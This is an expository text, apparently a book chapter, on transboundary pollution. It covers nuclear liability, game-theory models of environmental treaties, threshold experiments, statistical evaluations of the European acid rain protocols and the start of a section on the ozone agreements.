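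Removing a cap on liability helps only up to the value of the liable company. Japanese law set no cap on TEPCO's liability, but it required only ¥120 billion of financial security, under 1% of the compensation. The company could not have paid the rest and survived, so the state advanced the money. Japan's Board of Audit expects the state to recover it in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, and fifteen years later if TEPCO's share price stays where it is, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). Ziegler's *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima* (2026) reports that the board also warned that decommissioning could cost considerably more than planned.

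This also weakens the incentive to prevent disasters. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that does €130 billion of damage. A safety measure that halves the chance saves society €650,000 a year on average. If the operator is liable for only €700 million, the measure saves it €3,500 a year in liability, plus €25,000 if the accident would also destroy a plant worth €5 billion. An operator that considered only these savings would refuse to spend even €50,000 a year on the measure, so governments have to require such precautions directly.

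Compensation above the limits of insurance and pooled funds again depends on what a state is willing to pay. Japan was mostly supporting its own citizens, who vote and can sue in its courts. If most of the victims had been abroad, I doubt it would have paid as much.

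## Models and laboratory games: when sovereigns limit their own pollution

A government might cut pollution that lands abroad because the cut benefits its own country, even without pressure from voters or courts. Economists use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study when this happens. If self-interest is enough to produce restraint, the parties don't need a court or shared law.

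### When pollution flows one way

Suppose an upstream state can cut its pollution at a cost of 10, preventing damage worth 4 at home and 30 in the state downstream. Acting alone, it would lose 6, so it does nothing, although the two states together would gain 24. Both are better off if the downstream state, the victim, pays the polluter between 6 and 30 to make the cut.

The economist Ronald Coase analysed bargains of this kind in 1960. Meshel and Yahya, in *International Water Law and Fresh Water Dispute Resolution*, explain his argument with a railway whose sparks burn a farmer's crops. If bargaining costs nothing, the two sides will fit a spark guard whenever it is cheaper than the lost crops, and the law determines only who pays. Likewise, in the river example, if the downstream state had an enforceable right to clean water, the upstream state would offer at most 6 to be excused from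 the cut. The downstream state would want at least 30, so the upstream state would still make the cut, but at its own expense.

The duty to prevent harm gives the downstream state roughly this right in law. But where no court can enforce that duty, the polluter can act as though it had a right to pollute. That may help explain why Western governments paid much of the cost of enclosing the Chernobyl reactor.

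Bargaining is also expensive. The two sides have to measure the damage, agree on a price and check that the cut happens, and if this costs more than 24 there is no deal. *International Environmental Problems* (Mäler 1990) identifies information as the main difficulty when pollution flows one way. The upstream state knows its own costs best and has a reason to exaggerate them. If it can persuade its neighbour that the cut costs 25, it can demand 21 for a cut whose net cost to it is only 6.

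Unclear law makes bargaining harder still. In the dispute over Ethiopia's dam on the Blue Nile, Ethiopia relies on its right to a reasonable share of the water and Egypt on its right to be free from significant harm, so each can claim a right that the other would have to buy. Meshel and Yahya want the rule against significant harm to prevail because a clear starting point makes bargaining easier. But Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that even perfectly clear rights are not enough, because somebody must also enforce the bargain. A state paid in advance can keep the money and go on polluting, though yearly instalments would reduce that risk.

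### When each side pollutes the other

In the next case, two states pollute each other. A cut in pollution takes 10 from the state that makes it and gives 6 to each state. The table shows one state's result for each combination of choices.

| This state's choice | If the other cuts | If the other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | 2 | −4 |
| Do not cut | 6 | 0 |
| Do not cut, with a trade penalty | 1 | 0 |

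If both states cut their pollution, each ends up with 2. But each state does better by not cutting, whatever the other does. It gets 6 instead of 2 if the other cuts, and 0 instead of −4 if the other doesn't. Both governments can see this, so neither cuts and both get 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In the last row, a state that cuts pollution also penalizes one that doesn't by restricting trade, which lowers the holdout's payoff by 5. A state now does better by cutting if the other cuts (2 rather than 1), but still does better by not cutting if the other doesn't. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one where both states cut and one where neither does, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

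With more states, the same logic produces a tipping point. Suppose there are ten states, and a cut by one still costs it 10 and benefits each of the ten by 6. Suppose also that every member of the agreement imposes a trade loss of 1 on every outsider. Joining costs a state 4 (10 minus its own benefit of 6) and spares it a loss of 1 for each existing member, so it will join only once five others have. No state wants to be among the first five, which is a good reason to write a treaty that binds no one until enough states have ratified it.

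### The acid rain game

The Swedish economist Karl-Göran Mäler applied this reasoning to sulphur dioxide in Europe in 1989. He compared the outcome if each country considered only its own damage with the cuts that would be best for Europe as a whole. According to the textbook chapter *Strategic Interactions and the Environment*, he found that the best plan would leave some countries worse off and the winners would have to compensate them. A country is likely to lose from joint cuts if most of its sulphur lands elsewhere and little arrives from abroad.

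The textbook illustrates the point with invented figures for the United Kingdom and Sweden. When each country considers only its own interests, the UK's result is £27.0 million and Sweden's is £6.5 million. When they choose pollution cuts to maximise the total, the UK cuts more than two and a half times as much as before and its result falls to £23.4 million, while Sweden's rises to £15.4 million. The UK will agree only if Sweden pays it at least £3.6 million, and Sweden can pay up to £8.9 million without ending up worse off. Although each country pollutes the other, the bargain is the same as the one between the two states on the river.

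Real governments in the 1980s took positions that fit this pattern. *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* reports that British officials did not think acidification was a serious problem at home and were unwilling to introduce new sulphur controls. West Germany became much keener on controls after reports of widespread damage to its own forests.

*The acid rain game as a resource allocation process* (Kaitala, Mäler and Tulkens, 1993) uses estimated figures for a smaller case involving Finland, Russia and Estonia. The plan that was best for the three countries together cut emissions by 77% on Russia's Kola peninsula, by 44% in Estonia and by 3% to 13% in most other areas, but not at all in northern Finland. Cuts were cheapest in Kola, and neighbouring northern Finland valued avoiding damage about twenty times as highly as Kola did. Northern Finland's sulphur did not reach any of the other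 areas, so co-operation gave it no new reason to cut.

The three countries together would gain 688 million Finnish marks from the plan, but Estonia would lose unless someone compensated it. Kaitala and colleagues therefore added payments of 297 million marks from Finland. The countries would move towards the target in small steps. At each step, the payments would divide the gain so that no country's total costs rose and no country or pair of countries could do better with a plan of its own. Governments would need to know only the cost of the next cut and the current value of the damage, much less than Mäler's original game required.

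These results depend on the value the model assigns to damage. When Kaitala and colleagues doubled that value for Estonia, the joint gain rose to 717 million marks and Estonia's loss without payments fell by almost half. The payments fell to 286 million, and Estonia received less. An Estonian government might therefore have had some reason to play down how much acid rain bothered it. *The Acid Rain Differential Game* (Mäler and de Zeeuw, 1998) later added time to the analysis, using Great Britain and Ireland as its case. In its model, sulphur above a critical level gradually uses up the soil's capacity to neutralise acid, so each year of delay adds to the damage.

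All these models leave out domestic politics because they treat a country as a single decision-maker that adds up national costs and benefits. If cutting pollution eliminates thousands of jobs in one mining region and benefits everyone else a little, the region will probably lobby harder than everyone else, and the government may refuse a deal that would benefit the country. A government may also accept a deal that doesn't benefit the country when a small green party holds the balance of power in parliament. The models are therefore more useful for identifying possible deals than for predicting which ones governments will accept.

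### Why a treaty might stop at three members

Mäler and his colleagues studied how countries could share the gains from a joint plan, while the economist Scott Barrett studied how many would join one. His *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

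A paper from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through one of Barrett's models, in which ten identical countries share a pollutant. A country's net benefit is wQ − cq²/2, where Q is the total cut in pollution by all ten, q is its own cut, w is what each unit of the total is worth to it, and c determines how fast its costs rise. With w at 10 and c at 0.25, a country acting alone cuts 40 units, because any further cut would cost it more than the 10 per unit it gains. Treaty members also count the benefits to one another, so each cuts 80 units if there are two members, 120 if there are three, and so on.

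| Members | Cut by each member | Net benefit to a member | Net benefit to an outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

In the FAO paper's ten-country model, a country outside a two-member treaty gets a net benefit of 4,600 whether or not it joins, and the paper assumes that it joins. A fourth country would get 6,200 by staying out and 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. The treaty stops at three members and achieves about 12% of the possible gain. If all ten countries joined, any one of them could raise its net benefit from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving.

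In this model, the treaty would stop at three members even if 190 countries shared the pollutant. A member of a treaty with k members gains −(k − 1)(k − 3)/2 times w²/c by staying in rather than leaving. That gain is positive for two members, zero for three and negative for any larger number, and it does not depend on the total number of countries.

The remaining members can't punish a deserter very hard. When one of ten leaves, the other nine have one fewer partner to consider, so each cuts 40 units less pollution. They would follow through because it is in their interest, but the punishment is mild. The deserter saves 19,800 on its own cuts and loses only 7,200 in benefits from the smaller total cut.

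Larger treaties are possible if each additional unit of cuts brings less benefit than the last. Anywhere from none to all of the countries may then join, depending on the values assumed in the model. But many join only if acting together achieves little more than acting separately, because each member's obligations are then close to what it would do anyway and it has little to gain by leaving. A long list of members is therefore poor evidence that a treaty achieves much. About 150 countries signed the climate and biodiversity conventions of 1992, and the FAO paper raises the possibility that such agreements "merely codify" what countries would have done without them.

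Barrett argued in 2000 that requiring small cuts from every country can still be the better choice. If each of the ten countries in the example cut 80 units, the total net benefit would be 72,000, more than the three-member treaty provides. A country that dropped back to 40 units while the others kept cutting 80 would gain only 200, so even a small penalty would deter it. If all ten were cutting 400 units, a country that dropped to 40 would gain 16,200.

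Countries may also join for private benefits, which only members receive. The oil spill funds work partly this way because they compensate damage in member states. In the ten-country example, the fourth country would join for a private benefit worth a little over 600, but the tenth would need more than 12,600. Stricter treaties therefore need to offer much larger private benefits.

The assumption that all countries are identical makes the results look more exact than they are. It also leaves open which three would join, since each would rather stay outside. In reality, a large country that suffers badly may be willing to act almost alone, and a small one may not matter. Barrett's broader conclusion, that free riding is hardest to prevent when co-operation would achieve the most, does not depend on the number three.

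### Paying and punishing

Finland could solve Estonia's problem with money because Finland was the only payer. Suppose instead that the 30 units of downstream benefit in the river example were split equally among thirty states. Together they would pay the 6 that the polluter needs, but none would pay 6 alone to gain 1, and each hopes that the others will pay. Barrett concludes that side payments by themselves have "virtually no effect" on how much co-operation states can sustain when they also have to enforce the payments. He thinks the side payments in the ozone treaty mainly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut with the problem of getting them to pay poor ones.

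A trade penalty avoids this problem only if other states believe it will be imposed. The two-state example assumed that imposing a penalty does not reduce the imposing state's own payoff. If it reduces that payoff by 3, a state that has cut its pollution while its neighbour has not would go from −4 to −7 by imposing the penalty, so the neighbour may well guess that it won't.

Barrett thought the ozone treaty's trade restrictions were credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty, so restricting trade was in their own interest. Trade restrictions are less suited to greenhouse gases, because making almost any product releases some, and officials could hardly work out the emissions behind every import. Barrett (2008) added in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that powerful trade restrictions may lack legitimacy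 as well as credibility. Poor countries with little interest in the problem may reasonably resent them unless the restrictions come with payments.

Such penalties are hard to judge from their record. One that works perfectly is never used, because the threat of it leads everyone to join, but a penalty may also go unused because everyone joined for other reasons.

States can also use threats unrelated to trade. In 1972 Iceland extended its fishing zone to keep British trawlers out. Its coastguard cut the trawlers' lines, and Britain sent the navy. *Strategic Interactions and the Environment* recounts that the dispute ended in 1976 after Iceland threatened to close an important NATO base, with British boats agreeing to stay out of the zone from that December. Iceland was much weaker than Britain, but Britain needed the base more than it needed the fish. A model that covers only fishing or pollution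 leaves out this kind of leverage.

Members of environmental treaties nearly always comply with them. The usual explanations are reputation and selection, as with court judgments, but Barrett thinks both overlook the decision to take part. The worst a member can do is behave as if it had never joined, so a penalty large enough to stop it leaving is also large enough to stop it cheating.

### Neighbours who meet again

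If the two states with mutual pollution face the same choice every year instead of once, each can threaten to stop cutting pollution for good if the other cheats. A state that cheats gets 6 instead of 2 in the first year, a gain of 4, and then loses 2 every year afterwards. It comes out ahead by cheating only if its discount rate is above 50% a year, and few governments have a rate that high.

But the threat works only if the states catch cheating quickly. If cheating takes ten years to discover, an ordinary discount rate of 5% a year compounds to 63%, and cheating becomes worthwhile. Good monitoring can therefore help make an agreement possible, as well as show whether states obey it.

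A more serious objection is that states renegotiate. Permanently ending the cuts after someone cheats hurts everyone, so the states have good reason to forgive and start again, and a government that expects forgiveness need not fear the punishment. Two states can avoid this problem if the injured one insists that the cheat cut alone for a while. The injured state then gets 6 a year instead of 2, so it has little reason to forgive quickly.

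Full co-operation is much harder to sustain in a large group. With ten states, each gets 50 a year when all of them cut pollution. If one cheats and the other nine stop cutting while it makes amends, each of the nine gets only 6, so they would rather resume co-operation without punishing it. Barrett shows more generally that with three or more countries, there may be no treaty that sustains full co-operation and also survives renegotiation. He expects regional problems to be easier than global ones because fewer countries are involved and neighbours deal with each other more often. The Trail dispute was a regional problem of this kind, involving only two neighbouring countries that dealt with each other often.

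### Avoiding disaster in the laboratory

The threat of environmental disaster may sometimes serve as the penalty. If pollution beyond a certain threshold brings disaster for everyone, each country has a strong reason to do its share, provided that the others do theirs and everyone knows where the threshold is. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. They predicted that groups would succeed when they knew the threshold fairly precisely and fail when they didn't.

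For *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) recruited 500 players and put them in groups of ten. Each player had a €20 endowment and €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. The players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, neither of which was binding, and then decided once how many chips to buy.

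When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, an equal share was 15 chips, which cost a player €6 and saved €15 if the others did the same. In the other versions, the threshold was a random number within a range the players knew.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|
| 150 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | 0% |

The rules of the game explain the sharp change. Suppose the group's total is already inside the range. When the range is 100 to 200, one more €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by one in a hundred. That is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it, plus the usual €0.05, for a total of €0.20. A selfish player therefore keeps the euro, even though the chip is worth €2 to the ten players together. When the range is 145 to 155, the same chip lowers the chance by one in ten and is worth €1.55 to its buyer. A chip is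 worth exactly €1 to its buyer when the range is about 16 chips wide, which is between the width in the version where some groups succeeded and the widths in those where none did.

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether this holds when players meet repeatedly. They put 240 people at an Australian university into groups of six and gave each person $40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common account. If the account was below a threshold at the end, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 avoided this loss 90% of the time. Groups that knew only that it lay somewhere between $0 and $240 had an average chance of 42% of avoiding it. In an earlier experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues with the same two versions, the corresponding figures were 100% and about 42%.

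The drop in success makes the change in behaviour look larger than it was. Groups with the uncertain threshold paid in $101 on average, compared with $119 for groups that knew the threshold. Much of the difference in success arises because $120 guaranteed safety when the threshold was known but gave only an even chance of safety when it was uncertain. Uncertainty did reduce co-operation, since only three of the ten uncertain groups reached $120, compared with nine of the ten that knew the threshold. But the reduction was far smaller than in the single-round game, perhaps because players could watch one another's payments.

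In two other versions, the players learned halfway through that the range had narrowed. A range of $84 to $156 made no difference, and these groups had a 38% chance of avoiding disaster. A range of $108 to $132 clearly raised payments in the second half. The chance of avoiding disaster rose to 61%, but with ten groups in each version, that increase could have been luck. These players could have made themselves completely safe by paying $22 each, but only two of the ten groups did so. Most seemed content to aim for about $20 each and an even chance of losing nearly everything they had left.

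Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment on inequality by Tavoni and others. For the first three rounds, a computer made half of the players pay the maximum and the other half nothing, which left the second half much richer. Without communication, the rich kept paying less than the poor, and groups often failed. When players could announce what they intended to pay, the rich offered to make up the difference, the poor believed them, and many more groups succeeded. Communication therefore seems to help even when promises are not binding.

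Researchers disagree about whether not knowing the odds at all is worse for co-operation than knowing that every threshold in a range is equally likely. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites studies on both sides. The question matters for real pollution because governments don't know that every possible threshold is equally likely. But most of the cross-border pollution that has reached courts has no such threshold. At Trail, for example, more smoke meant more damage. Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups co-operated even less when there was no threshold than when there was an uncertain one.

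The obvious weakness of all these experiments is their low stakes. Players in the Australian study took home about $20 on average, half of it for turning up. They didn't risk losing a job or an election, and no industry lobbied them between rounds. A government facing real ruin might take more care than a student with $40, but prevention would also cost it far more. The Australian players were also much more generous than self-interest would suggest. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested groups facing the uncertain threshold would pay in about $11, roughly a ninth of what the real groups paid. Some of the co-operation in the laboratory must therefore come from fairness or goodwill, and governments may have less of both when their own voters bear the cost.

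## Statistical studies of the acid rain agreements

Since 1979, European governments have made a series of agreements on acid rain. Economists have decades of emissions figures for dozens of countries, so they can compare those that joined each agreement with those that did not. If treaties make states cut pollution more than they otherwise would, the difference should be visible in these figures.

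### Acid lakes and a series of protocols

Power stations and factories that burn coal and oil release sulphur dioxide, which forms acid in the air. The sulphur can stay in the air for up to a week and come down hundreds of miles away. In the 1960s scientists began to connect sulphur from the rest of Europe with the acid lakes of Scandinavia, where fish were dying. *Science-policy cooperation has improved air quality in Europe*, from the Finnish Environment Institute (SYKE), describes how Nordic scientists formed an expert group on the question in the early 1970s. Isaksen's *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (2018) recounts that several governments still doubted the connection until further studies confirmed it between 1972 and 1977.

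In November 1979, governments from both sides of the Cold War adopted a convention on long-range air pollution in Geneva. They promised only to "endeavour to limit" pollution and to reduce it gradually "as far as possible". The convention now has 51 parties and eight protocols, according to AirClim's *Air pollution abatement*. A protocol is a further treaty that each party can choose whether to join.

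The Helsinki Protocol of 1985, the first of the agreements to set a numerical target, required its members to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. The percentage was the same for every country, regardless of what the cuts would cost or where its sulphur landed. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join.

The Oslo Protocol of 1994 replaced the uniform cut with a separate ceiling for each country, based on critical loads, the amounts of deposited pollution that ecosystems can bear without lasting damage. Concawe, a research body of the European oil industry, notes that critical loads in the most sensitive parts of northern Europe are up to a hundred times lower than in much of the south. Britain, Ireland and Greece joined this protocol although they had stayed out of the first.

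The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 set national limits on emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds (vapours from fuels, paints and solvents). Governments revised it in 2012, adding fine particles and setting percentage cuts from 2005 levels to be met by 2020. The revision took effect in 2019.

The United States and Canada made their own agreement in 1991, each promising to limit its sulphur dioxide emissions. The American promise largely repeated cuts that Congress had written into the Clean Air Act the year before.

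### A table of who pollutes whom

A shared monitoring programme, EMEP, supplies the figures for the European negotiations. Governments report their emissions, stations across the continent measure the air and rain, and scientists use a weather model to work out where each country's sulphur came down. A 1984 protocol secured the programme's funding by requiring each member to pay a fixed share of the cost.

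The result is a table with the polluting countries along the top and the receiving countries down the side. Murdoch and Sandler, in *A Tale of Two Collectives*, a working paper of 1994, reproduce the one for 1985, which covers 26 countries. These are some of its entries, in tons of sulphur:

| Landing in | From Britain | From East Germany | From Norway | From Sweden | From all 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
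| Britain | 476,100 | 16,800 | 200 | 400 | 546,600 |
| East Germany | 15,400 | 668,200 | 100 | 700 | 851,500 |
| Norway | 21,200 | 12,800 | 11,300 | 5,400 | 105,500 |
| Sweden | 20,500 | 32,300 | 3,600 | 43,000 | 219,400 |

Closing every smokestack in Norway would have removed only 11% of the sulphur that fell there. Almost twice as much came from Britain, which produced 87% of the sulphur that fell on its own territory.

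Dividing an entry by the polluter's total emissions gives the share that falls on the receiving country, which shows how much a cut would spare it. Britain emitted about 1.86 million tons in 1985, of which 1.1% fell on Norway and 26% on Britain. Much of the rest fell at sea. A British cut of 100,000 tons would spare Norway about 1,100 tons and Britain about 25,600. Murdoch and Sandler found that these shares barely change from year to year, so governments could estimate the benefits of a proposed cut before agreeing to it.

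The table gave Norway and Sweden a figure to present to each polluter in the bargaining, which the Trail farmers had lacked for years. It also showed that the two countries had almost nothing to offer Britain in return, which is the one-sided bargain of the acid rain game. The Oslo negotiators later used the same kind of calculation to decide who should cut emissions.

In a hypothetical case, two power stations in different countries send sulphur to a group of lakes that receives more acid than it can take without damage. The first station drops 10% of its sulphur there and can cut emissions for $300 a ton, while the second drops 2% there and can cut them for $100 a ton. Keeping one ton out of the lakes costs $3,000 at the first station and $5,000 at the second, so the cheapest plan starts with the first, even though cutting a ton of emissions costs more there. The Helsinki rule would have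 required both countries to cut by the same percentage.

### Cuts that came before the signatures

Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80% since the 1990s, according to SYKE. The Helsinki members in Isaksen's study had promised to cut their emissions by 30% from the 1980 level, and by 1993 they had cut them by 49% on average.

The figures in Murdoch and Sandler's appendix make it possible to compare members with non-members. For eight western European countries, the cuts from 1980 levels work out as follows:

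| Country | Ratified Helsinki | Cut by 1985 | Cut by 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Yes | 51% | 77% |
| France | Yes | 56% | 62% |
| Norway | Yes | 29% | 61% |
| Sweden | Yes | 44% | 67% |
| West Germany | Yes | 25% | 71% |
| Britain | No | 24% | 23% |
| Ireland | No | 37% | 24% |
| Spain | No | 34% | 30% |

The treaty may not explain why, as the last column shows, its members went on cutting emissions after 1985 while the other countries stopped or slipped back. Eight of the 17 countries that Murdoch and Sandler list as ratifying, including Austria, France and Sweden, had already met the target in the year they signed. France was replacing oil and coal with nuclear power, mainly for reasons unrelated to acid rain. West Germany made its largest cuts after 1985, but in 1983, after reports of damage to its forests, it had already ordered its big power stations to remove sulphur.

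If states join a treaty because they already plan to do what it requires, members will outperform non-members even if the treaty changes nothing. Statisticians call this selection. Murdoch and Sandler thought that for many countries the earlier cuts "served as a blueprint for the treaty stipulations", which would mean that emissions influenced the treaty at least as much as the reverse.

### What the studies found

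Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997) analysed 25 European countries from 1980 to 1990. They modelled each government as choosing its own cuts based on what its neighbours did, and the model fitted the sulphur figures well. In the preferred version of the model in the working paper, countries that ratified Helsinki went about 123,000 tons further beyond the 30% mark than otherwise similar countries that did not. There was also free riding, as a country cut about four tons less for each ton of sulphur that other countries' extra cuts kept off its territory. But the model takes ratification as given, so the 123,000 tons could reflect the kind of country that ratified rather than the effect of ratifying.

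Their results for nitrogen oxides were much weaker. More than half of nitrogen oxide emissions came from vehicles, which are harder for a government to control than a few dozen power stations. Nitrogen oxides also travel further than sulphur. In 1985, about 26% of Britain's sulphur fell on Britain, but under 3% of its nitrogen oxides did. A country therefore keeps far more of the benefit when it cuts sulphur, and this alone might explain why governments promised to cut sulphur by 30% but in 1988 agreed only to hold nitrogen oxides at their 1987 level.

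Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, accounted for the fact that countries chose whether to join the Helsinki Protocol. Using data on 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994, they found that members had cut their emissions significantly but that the protocol had no discernible effect.

Most later work uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in members' behaviour with the change in non-members'. If members' emissions fell by 2% a year before a treaty and 6% a year after it, while non-members' emissions were flat before and fell by 2% a year after, the annual decline sped up by 4 percentage points for members and 2 for non-members. The treaty's estimated effect is the difference, 2 points. The method assumes that the decline would have sped up equally in both groups without the treaty, which is doubtful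 if members joined because they were already about to cut emissions faster.

Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011), in *Do collective actions clear common air?*, applied this method to 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. They also let each country's emissions follow their own curve over time, and found no significant effect from either the Helsinki or the Oslo Protocol.

Aakvik and Tjøtta's earlier working paper, from 2007, better shows how uncertain that result is. Using a simpler allowance for each country's trend, they estimated that Helsinki reduced emissions by 3.1% a year and Oslo by 4.0%. To test whether chance could produce such figures, they created 1,000 sets of fake protocols, randomly assigned countries to them, and estimated their "effects". The real estimates stood out from the fake ones under some methods of random assignment, but not under the most realistic method, in which a country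 stayed in its fake protocol for the whole period.

A reduction of 3.1% a year would be large, since it compounds to about 22% over the eight years studied. But the usual margin of error around that estimate runs from a reduction of about 7% a year to an increase of 1%. The data are therefore consistent with either a very useful treaty or a useless one, so "no significant effect" does not mean that the effect was close to zero.

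Isaksen used another method and reached a much more favourable result. She compared each of twelve Helsinki members with a "synthetic" version of it, a weighted average of non-members whose emissions had followed a similar path up to 1980. Her data covered the whole world from 1970, but she left out Germany, Poland and other countries where the end of communism had transformed the economy. By 1993, emissions had fallen by 49% in the members and by 27% in the synthetic versions, so she attributed about 22 percentage points of the members' reduction to the agreement.

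She also suggests a reason for the earlier null results. When she reran the analysis using Aakvik and Tjøtta's method, letting each country follow its own trend removed the effect completely. A steady fall in emissions caused by a treaty looks much like a downward trend, so a model that subtracts the trend can also subtract the treaty's effect.

Isaksen's estimate depends heavily on the starting year. Her main version starts in 1980, just after the convention, because governments might have begun cutting emissions in anticipation of a protocol. Nearly all of the estimated effect in that version had appeared by the fifth year, at about the time governments were signing. When she starts in 1987, the year the Helsinki Protocol entered into force, the effect is small and statistically insignificant.

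That brings the selection problem back, because from 1985 onwards governments decided whether to ratify knowing how far their emissions had already fallen. Matching countries on their record before 1980 cannot correct for a choice they made with five more years of results. Isaksen acknowledges this reading but thinks the first convention is the natural starting point for judging the whole framework. But Britain and the United States, which are among the countries she used most often to build the twins, had also joined that convention.

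In all the studies, members cut emissions more than non-members, but there is little reason to think that signing at Helsinki caused the difference. The evidence of an effect is somewhat stronger for nitrogen oxides. Isaksen found that members' emissions were 18% below those of their synthetic controls ten years after 1987. She also reports that an earlier difference-in-differences study by Bratberg and others found that members' emissions fell about 2.1% a year faster than non-members'. Other comparisons of this kind have produced conflicting results for nitrogen oxides.

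The evidence on the Oslo Protocol is less encouraging. Finus and Tjøtta, whose work Isaksen also summarises, compared its targets with those a model predicted each country would choose for itself. The two sets of targets were very close, much as Barrett's theory would predict for a treaty with many members and no penalties.

### What comparing members with non-members misses

Defenders of the acid rain regime can reply that all these comparisons understate its effect because they measure only the difference between members and non-members. If the monitoring programme persuaded governments that sulphur was killing lakes and forests, it persuaded those outside the protocols as well. Suppose that better science and diplomatic pressure from the regime led members to cut emissions by 25% and non-members by 20%. A comparison of the two groups would show an effect of 5 percentage points and miss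 most of what the regime achieved.

When Isaksen removed countries that belonged to the convention but not to Helsinki from her comparison pool, the average estimated effect over the period rose from 18% to 28%. This is some evidence that the convention reduced emissions in those countries too. But her blends of comparison countries then relied more on places such as Australia, Japan and Chile, which may be worse matches for European countries.

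Britain is harder for the defenders to explain. It had the monitoring results, and its neighbours had been complaining for years, yet its emissions were slightly higher in 1990 than in 1985. It joined the Oslo Protocol only in the 1990s, when its power companies were switching from coal to cheap gas. Pressure may have eventually helped change British policy, but the statistics cannot separate its effect from that of fuel prices.

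The science probably mattered most where it revealed damage at home, as in West Germany. A regime that works by showing each government its own losses can do much good without enforcement, but it offers little to a victim whose neighbour suffers none of the harm it causes.

### The record of other treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) examines treaties beyond those on acid rain. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team spent ten years on the work. They searched 11 databases and sifted 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, then combined the estimates from the 82 better studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what they were meant to.

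Enforcement was the only treaty design feature that seemed to make a difference and that negotiators could change. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman recommend enforcement for environmental treaties, among others. Their recommendation agrees with Barrett's view that demanding treaties need penalties.

The finding deserves some caution because combining studies does not remove the faults they share. If most of them compare members with non-members, the synthesis will also miss benefits that reached both groups. States may also accept enforcement mainly when they already want a treaty to work, in which case enforcement would partly reflect their commitment rather than cause it. Many of the treaties counted as failures may resemble the Helsinki Protocol, for which the data are too limited to rule out a substantial effect.

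The acid rain protocols had no penalties, but many of their members also belonged to the European Community, where the European Commission could take a member state to the European Court of Justice without its consent. In 1988 the Community adopted a directive limiting sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from large combustion plants. Britain, which had refused the 30% cut at Helsinki, agreed under the directive to cut sulphur dioxide from its existing large plants by 60% by 2003. Some of the later fall in emissions may therefore be due to Community law, although Austria, Norway and Sweden, all outside the Community at the time, had each cut their sulphur emissions by more than 60% by 1990.

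## Atmospheric measurements and the ozone agreements

Every state has joined the treaties that protect the ozone layer, so statisticians cannot compare members with non-members. Scientists can instead check governments' reports against measurements of the air, because the main gases that the treaties restrict come almost entirely from factories and stay in the air for decades.

### Why every state is both source and victim

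Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam because they don't burn, aren't poisonous and react with almost nothing. Their low reactivity also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over several years they drift up to the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

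In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off the CFCs. A chlorine atom removes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. The removed atom then bonds with a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it becomes part of a less reactive compound. Bromine from halons (firefighting gases) and some pesticides destroys ozone in the same way.

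Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaties, explains that a ring of strong winds traps very cold air there each winter, and clouds that form in the cold speed up the destruction of ozone.

CFCs last long enough for the winds to mix them through both hemispheres, so a tonne from Britain does the same damage over Australia as a tonne from Japan. No state is upwind of the others, as Britain was of Norway in the acid rain dispute, and every state that emits CFCs also harms itself. The losses are still unequal. Sweden had more to fear than India, because ozone thins most towards the poles and fair-skinned people are more prone to skin cancer.

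### How the treaties work

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to co-operate on monitoring and research but did not require them to cut CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

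The Protocol limits production and consumption. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 10,000 tonnes, imports 2,000 and exports 5,000 consumes 7,000. The consumption limit also covers countries that import all their CFCs. The Protocol weights each gas by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys.

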